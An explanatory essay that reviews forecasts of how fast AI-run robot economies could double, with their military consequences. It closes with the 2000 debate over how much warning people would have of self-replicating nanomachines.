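How quickly a country can rebuild data centres or restock its missiles depends on the factories it already has. Industry adds factories slowly, partly because each one needs workers, who can't be manufactured. If robots could do all the work of building mines, power plants, factories and more robots, physical capacity could grow by doubling, as the supply of computing does now. Forecasters call this an industrial explosion and estimate that the machines would at first double in number about once a year, whereas production of today's robots doubles about every three years. In 2000 the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas studied a far more extreme case, microscopic machines that double every 100 seconds, to find out whether anyone could stop them in time.

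### Three stages

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, divides an industrial explosion into three stages. An AI workforce can copy itself as fast as it gets chips, but building millions of robots would take years even with a perfect design. Davidson and Hadshar therefore expect the industrial explosion to start later and go more slowly than the rapid growth of AI's mental abilities. They call the note rough and say they aren't very confident in its conclusions.

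At first, people would still do the physical work, but AI would direct them. A worker might wear a camera and microphone and get advice on every step. The best manual workers produce up to twice as much as the average, and the best firms about three times as much as the average firm. Office workers who lose their jobs to AI could also double the number of manual workers. Multiplying these gives 2 × 3 × 2 = 12, or about ten times today's physical output, and in principle the change could come quickly. The figure looks high, because the best firms presumably owe part of their advantage to better workers, so the first two factors overlap, and because manual workers already far outnumber office workers worldwide. That much output would also need many more machines and materials, which would have to be made first.

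Then robots would replace the human workers. A single robot would not build a copy of itself. A network of factories would do it together, each making parts for machines in the others. Davidson and Hadshar estimate in two ways how fast such a network could double:

- American manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If all that value were new buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. Better management by AI might make this two to four times faster.
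- A humanoid robot costs about $100,000. If it works day and night and is twice as productive as an average worker, it does $240,000 of work a year and pays for itself in five months. But the robots would also have to build new factories, and building them in a hurry is expensive, which raises the estimate to between one and two years. Saving the cost of human engineers and managers brings it back to about one.

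Both methods suggest a year or less, though one passage in the appendix has an estimate of "a few years". The paper gives less weight to the second method, which measures how long a robot takes to earn back its price at today's wages, not how long robots take to build another robot.

Finally, very small machines would replace larger ones. They are faster to build because they have more surface for their weight and so can take in material faster. Two fruit flies can become about 200 in eight days, a doubling time of just over a day, and rats in good conditions double in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar conclude from these animals that machines might eventually double in days or weeks. Flies and rats show that something with a brain can multiply that fast, but they eat food in which plants have already collected the energy and the right chemicals. A machine that starts from rock has much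 more to do. On the other hand, evolution may not have found the fastest possible design.

### A two-industry example

A factory that makes soft drinks adds to the value of manufacturing but doesn't help build another factory. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, avoids this problem in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) by using national input-output tables. These record what each industry buys from the others, and companion tables record what equipment it owns.

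A hypothetical economy has only two industries, machine factories and steel mills, and robots do all the work. Making $1 of machines a year takes $1 worth of installed machines and uses up 40 cents of steel. Making $1 of steel a year takes $1.50 worth of machines. A tenth of all machines wear out every year.

| Industry | Machines installed | Output a year |
|---|---|---|
| Machine factories | $100 billion | $100 billion of machines |
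| Steel mills | $60 billion | $40 billion of steel |

The factories use all the steel. Of the $100 billion of new machines, $16 billion replace worn-out ones, and the other $84 billion add to a stock of $160 billion. The economy therefore grows at a rate of 84/160, or 52.5% a year. If every machine starts work as soon as it is finished,

doubling time = ln 2 / growth rate = 0.693 / 0.525 = 1.3 years

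This division of the machines would give the fastest lasting growth, because more mills would leave some steel unused and fewer would leave the factories short of steel. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the best proportions for any number of industries.

Binder did this for about 400 American industries, using 2017 tables, and assumed no new technology except the robots and AI that replace workers. The results below are for plants that run around the clock except during maintenance. Each row adds an assumption to the ones above it.

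| Assumption | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.8 years |
| Robots and AI computing cost money | 0.9 years |
| Mining and energy become more expensive | 1.0 years |
| New equipment and buildings take time to finish | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 2.2 years |

Tables for other rich countries give similar results. If labour were free and plants were used as they are now, doubling times would range from about one year in France to 1.8 years in Germany. Today's economies grow far more slowly because they consume about four-fifths of what they make and lack the workers to staff many more factories.

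In Binder's table, a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 years to 2.1 if plants are used as they are now. Growth would still be extremely fast, but the cost of robots clearly matters. Binder understates this effect in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), a shorter essay for general readers, where he writes that even a tenfold rise wouldn't affect growth significantly.

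The agreement between Forethought and Binder is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Binder suggested Davidson and Hadshar's first method, and both methods compare the value of American equipment with what it produces. Binder's calculation is more convincing because it includes the mines, power plants and builders that manufacturing depends on.

### The slow first doubling

No country has an economy built for making machines. Suppose $120 billion of the $160 billion of machines in the example were in bakeries, and factories and mills shared the rest. The factories and mills could make only $25 billion of machines a year. Of that, $16 billion would be replacements, so the stock would grow by less than 6% in the first year instead of 52.5%.

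The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates how long the actual American economy would take to shift its mix of industries without lowering living standards. Machinery and metal production could double within months because they start small. Energy is the slowest important industry to grow, because it is already large and power plants need a lot of equipment. Binder therefore uses energy output as a measure of the whole economy. If half of all output is invested and construction delays average half a year, energy output doubles after 4.3 years, again 2.3 years later, and then every year.

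Binder finds that if a government tore down houses and shops for their materials, it would speed this up by a few months at most. People are using most of those buildings, and houses contain little that a factory needs.

### What robot makers can produce now

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) starts from existing factories instead. The Epoch AI study assumes that ordinary people run the expansion and mostly sets aside the possibility that robots will build robots.

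| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Production doubles every |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

The average is about three years, but no type of robot is typical. Humanoids are growing fastest, though from a tiny base, and most buyers want them for research or marketing. Robotic arms, which already do useful factory work, are growing slowest.

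If robots suddenly became able to do most manual work, demand for them would be almost unlimited, but production could not rise much until new factories opened. A factory takes six to nine months to build in China, regardless of cost, and two years or more in most Western countries. Western companies could convert a car plant in six to ten months. Building the factories would take few people. Making ten million humanoids a year would require about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, which would take 40,000 people to build and 40,000 to 120,000 to run. Since a robot running around the clock works about as many hours as four people, each year's output would add the working hours of 40 million people.

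Parts are a tighter limit. Motors spin fast but weakly, so each joint of a robot needs a reducer, a set of precise gears that trades speed for force. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, one of the three main types, and a simple humanoid needs six:

3 million / 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year

A second type of reducer, of which each humanoid needs four, gives the same limit on humanoid production. The limit is about 30 times 2025 production, so humanoid makers would reach it in two and a half years at the present growth rate. In practice they would reach it sooner, because other industries need reducers too. Robots with skilful hands could need three times as many reducers.

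The limit can rise, since reducers are much easier to make than computer chips. Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could increase reducer output 10 to 30 times by 2030, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. They also looked at wartime production. American fighter plane output grew by a factor of 1.25 a year before the Second World War and 2.8 a year during it. But synthetic rubber took four years to grow from almost nothing into an industry, even with government money.

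These findings are more compatible with Binder's than they seem. His model has about 20 million robots in use in its fourth year, which he considers broadly comparable with Epoch AI's estimates. Epoch AI's study mainly covers the first few years, when people build the robots, while Binder's mainly covers what could happen once the robots can run the whole supply chain. Neither study shows that AI and robots will become good enough to do that. A reader who shared Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder commented that his work shows an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little information about how likely it is.

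Binder accepts part of this. He says economists who forecast slow growth are implicitly forecasting that full automation won't happen, and that they may be right. But he doesn't think automation has to be complete. If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could move to that one, and production could grow 20-fold before a shortage of workers limited it. This is Amdahl's law with s equal to 1/20. The 20-fold figure assumes that the freed workers can learn the remaining task, which would be hard if the task were, for example, repairing chip-making machines.

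### Learning and energy

Doubling could speed up as manufacturers learn. In many industries, costs halve after production has doubled a certain number of times. If robots become half as expensive to make, the same factories can make twice as many, and the doubling time halves. Davidson and Hadshar expect this to happen after every one to five doublings. Starting from a doubling time of one year, six such improvements would bring it below a week:

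| Doublings needed to halve the cost | Time until robots double in under a week | Growth by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 64-fold |
| 3 | 6 years | 260,000-fold |
| 5 | 10 years | a billionfold |

In the last row, the number of humanoids would grow from 100,000 to 100 trillion. Davidson and Hadshar think 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power that many, at 100 watts each. If learning is that slow, the robots would reach this energy limit at about the time their number could double in a week.

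There are no reliable data on how quickly robot costs fall with production, so this range comes from other industries, including chemicals, electronics and farming. For computer chips, Forethought's table gives only 0.2 doublings, while the usual figures suggest two or three. The note explains that this estimate counts doublings of total research spending, not of chips made, and assumes that research on robots would double whenever the number of robots does. The note also treats chips as an exception. A more serious problem, which Forethought concedes, is that factories, mines or power lines may improve more slowly than robots, and the slowest of them could hold back the rest. Binder's calculation doesn't depend on learning, because he holds technology fixed.

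Energy also limits how fast a robot economy can grow. A solar panel has to run for some time before it has produced as much energy as it took to make. If that payback time is a year and all the energy goes into making more panels, the number of panels doubles in about 0.7 years. A robot economy also needs energy for everything else, and if only half goes into making panels, doubling takes about 1.4 years.

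Defenders of faster growth reply that no law of nature fixes the payback time, and that duckweed, a floating plant that lives on sunlight, can double in a few days. Duckweed shows what might eventually be possible, but it is weak evidence about the first decade of robot factories. Binder responds by including the cost of power. If solar panels and batteries replace fossil fuels at the prices expected for 2030, his doubling time rises from 0.9 years to 1.5. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he accepts that payback time has a minimum, because a machine needs some material and each kilogram takes some energy to produce. Better engineering can reduce both amounts, but not to zero.

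### When growth becomes military power

Suppose two states start with equal industries. One doubles its output every year and the other every three years. After t years, the first state's lead is

lead = 2^(t/1 − t/3)

After three years, the faster state produces eight times as much as at the start and the slower one twice as much, so the lead is 4 to 1. After six years it is 16 to 1. Binder notes that even if both economies double every year, the one that starts two years earlier produces four times as much as the other.

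The calculation assumes that the faster state already has the right industries. If it still had to go through Binder's transition, its energy output would take 4.3 years to double. By then, a rival doubling every three years would have grown 2.7-fold and be ahead. Against a rival growing at an ordinary 3% a year, the faster state would lead by about 1.8 to 1.

Arsenals also grow more slowly than production, because they contain weapons from earlier years. If each state starts with ten years' worth of weapons and keeps spending the same share of its output on new ones, then in three years the faster state adds another ten years' worth at the original rate, and the slower one adds 4.3. The faster state then has a 4-to-1 lead in production but only a 1.4-to-1 lead in weapons. Its arsenal doesn't become four times the size of the slower state's until nearly six years after the start. Complex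 missiles would take even longer to reach that lead, because they take years to deliver.

The faster state also has to choose between weapons and growth. Binder estimates that an economy reinvesting only half its output doubles every 20 months. If the faster state spent the other half on weapons, its lead in production after three years would be 1.7 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. A state that expects to be safe for a few years should build factories first and weapons later, but that leaves it with a modest arsenal just when its rivals have the most reason to attack.

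Industrial strength would probably add to military power first through simple weapons. Even without large factories, workshops were soon making more than 2 million small attack drones a year for the war in Ukraine, and Denain and Rivière think the world could make 100 to 200 million drones of all kinds a year by the end of 2030 if demand surged. Robots could also reduce the need for soldiers and arms workers, so a small country with an automated industry might outfight a much larger one. But a rival with nuclear weapons could still threaten the factories, no matter how many there were.

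Binder thinks competition would make it hard for any country to refuse the technology, since a neighbour that accepted it would soon be far richer and better armed. He also worries that a government that no longer needed its people as taxpayers or soldiers might stop listening to them, as some oil states already have.

### Machines that double in 100 seconds

In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler warned that microscopic machines able to copy themselves in the open might consume the living world, a danger now known as "gray goo". No one has built such machines. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, asked how fast they could in theory consume the living world and how much warning people would have.

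He estimated that the smallest possible machine would weigh 1.7 × 10^−18 kg and need at least about 100 seconds to copy itself. The carbon in all living things could supply at most 1.2 × 10^15 kg of such machines. Growing from one machine to that mass takes

log2(1.2 × 10^15 / 1.7 × 10^−18) = 109 doublings

At 100 seconds each, about 109 doublings would take 10,900 seconds, or three hours. Freitas puts the total at roughly 10,000 seconds. Even at the speed of the fastest bacteria, which double in 15 to 20 minutes, the same growth would take little more than a day.

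Heat makes such speed hard to sustain. Freitas assumed that the machines would release about 100 million joules for every kilogram they built. Converting all 5 × 10^15 kg of living matter would then release 5 × 10^23 joules. The Earth can get rid of extra heat only by becoming warmer and radiating more. If the machines are to warm it by no more than 4°C, about the level that he thought climate scientists would notice immediately, they can release only around 10^16 watts:

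5 × 10^23 / 10^16 = 5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 19 months

Freitas rounded this to 20 months. He concluded that defenders could detect a fast attack by its heat and would have time to respond to a slow one. In the race inequality, the attack would take longer than detection and response combined. He recommended constant infrared monitoring from satellites, research on defences and an international moratorium on building machines that can feed and copy themselves in the open.

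### How late the alarm comes

Within days, the programmer Hal Finney objected in an email discussion that the 20 months apply only if the machines limit their own growth to avoid notice (Finney, 2000, *Freitas on Gray Goo*). An attacker who wanted to destroy life would have no reason to wait. The heat would stop the machines from using all living matter, but it would also kill everything.

In a later message, Finney calculated how long the warning would be if the machines kept doubling every 100 seconds. He found that the heat needed to bring the planet to the boiling point of water is about 70 times the heat needed to warm it by 4°C. That is a little over six doublings, or about ten minutes. With less rounding, the factor is nearer 40 and the time about nine minutes. The following timeline applies Freitas's figures to a single machine at the start:

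| Event | Doublings | Time |
|---|---|---|
| First machine starts | 0 | 0 |
| Enough heat to warm Earth by 4°C in the long run | 92 | 2 h 34 min |
| Enough heat to bring it to 100°C in the long run | 97 | 2 h 42 min |
| All living matter used up, if heat didn't interfere | 109 | 3 h 2 min |

Real thermometers would give even less warning, because air takes time to warm up. By Freitas's figures, heating the whole atmosphere by 4°C at 10^16 watts would take more than three weeks. A rise in global temperature could therefore reveal the 20-month attack but not the three-hour one. Satellites that detect hot surfaces would give more warning.

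More sensitive instruments help less than one might expect. In any process that grows by doubling,

warning time = doubling time × log2(dangerous size / smallest size detected)

An instrument a thousand times as sensitive detects the growth ten doublings earlier. How much time that buys depends on the doubling time:

| Doubling time | Extra warning from a thousandfold better sensor |
|---|---|
| 100 seconds | 17 minutes |
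| 20 minutes | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| 1 week | 10 weeks |
| 1 year | 10 years |

Finney's main point is that the machines are still undetectable only minutes or an hour before they become noticeable. The same formula is reassuring for robot factories that double every year, since rivals would have years to notice them.

Finney also thought Freitas had compared weak attackers with strong defenders. The attacking machines used energy less efficiently than green plants, while one proposed defence would have sent tiny robots to inspect every plant and animal cell on Earth about once a year. If the attackers needed only a tenth as much energy, a version of the attack that Freitas expected to take seven months would take three weeks. Yudkowsky (2000) agreed with this criticism.

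Robert Bradbury (2000), in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, defended Freitas's paper. He argued that it was meant to set limits, and that machines probably could not be both fast and efficient, because processes that waste little energy tend to be slow. He also argued that early machines would be less efficient than living things, which have had billions of years to improve. In a second message, he added that growth would be uneven because deserts, polar regions and the open sea offer too little material or energy. Local hot spots would therefore appear long before the whole planet warmed. A network of air and water monitors could also detect chemical changes.

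These replies work best against an accident that starts in one place. Finney answered that a deliberate attack could begin in too many places at once to deal with one by one. Eugene Leitl (2000) doubted that distant heat sensors would detect enough, and wanted sensors and defences throughout the landscape. Bradbury himself expected even a prepared defence to take days to weeks to deploy. That is fast enough for an attack that takes seven or twenty months, but too slow for one that takes three hours. To stop the fastest attack, the defence would have to be in place everywhere beforehand and act without waiting for a human decision.

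Such a defence would be dangerous too. The computer scientist Bill Joy called it "so outlandishly dangerous" that he couldn't imagine anyone trying to deploy it. In response, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) argues that a research ban would fail and would mainly slow down responsible groups working on defences. It proposes banning only the dangerous kinds of machine and regulating the rest.

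In a 2004 paper, Drexler played down his original warning about self-replicating machines. He wrote that tiny factories could be highly productive without copying themselves, moving around or using natural resources, and that there was little incentive to build machines that did these things. By then he was more concerned about ordinary weapons, because they would be easier to build and more likely to attract investment.
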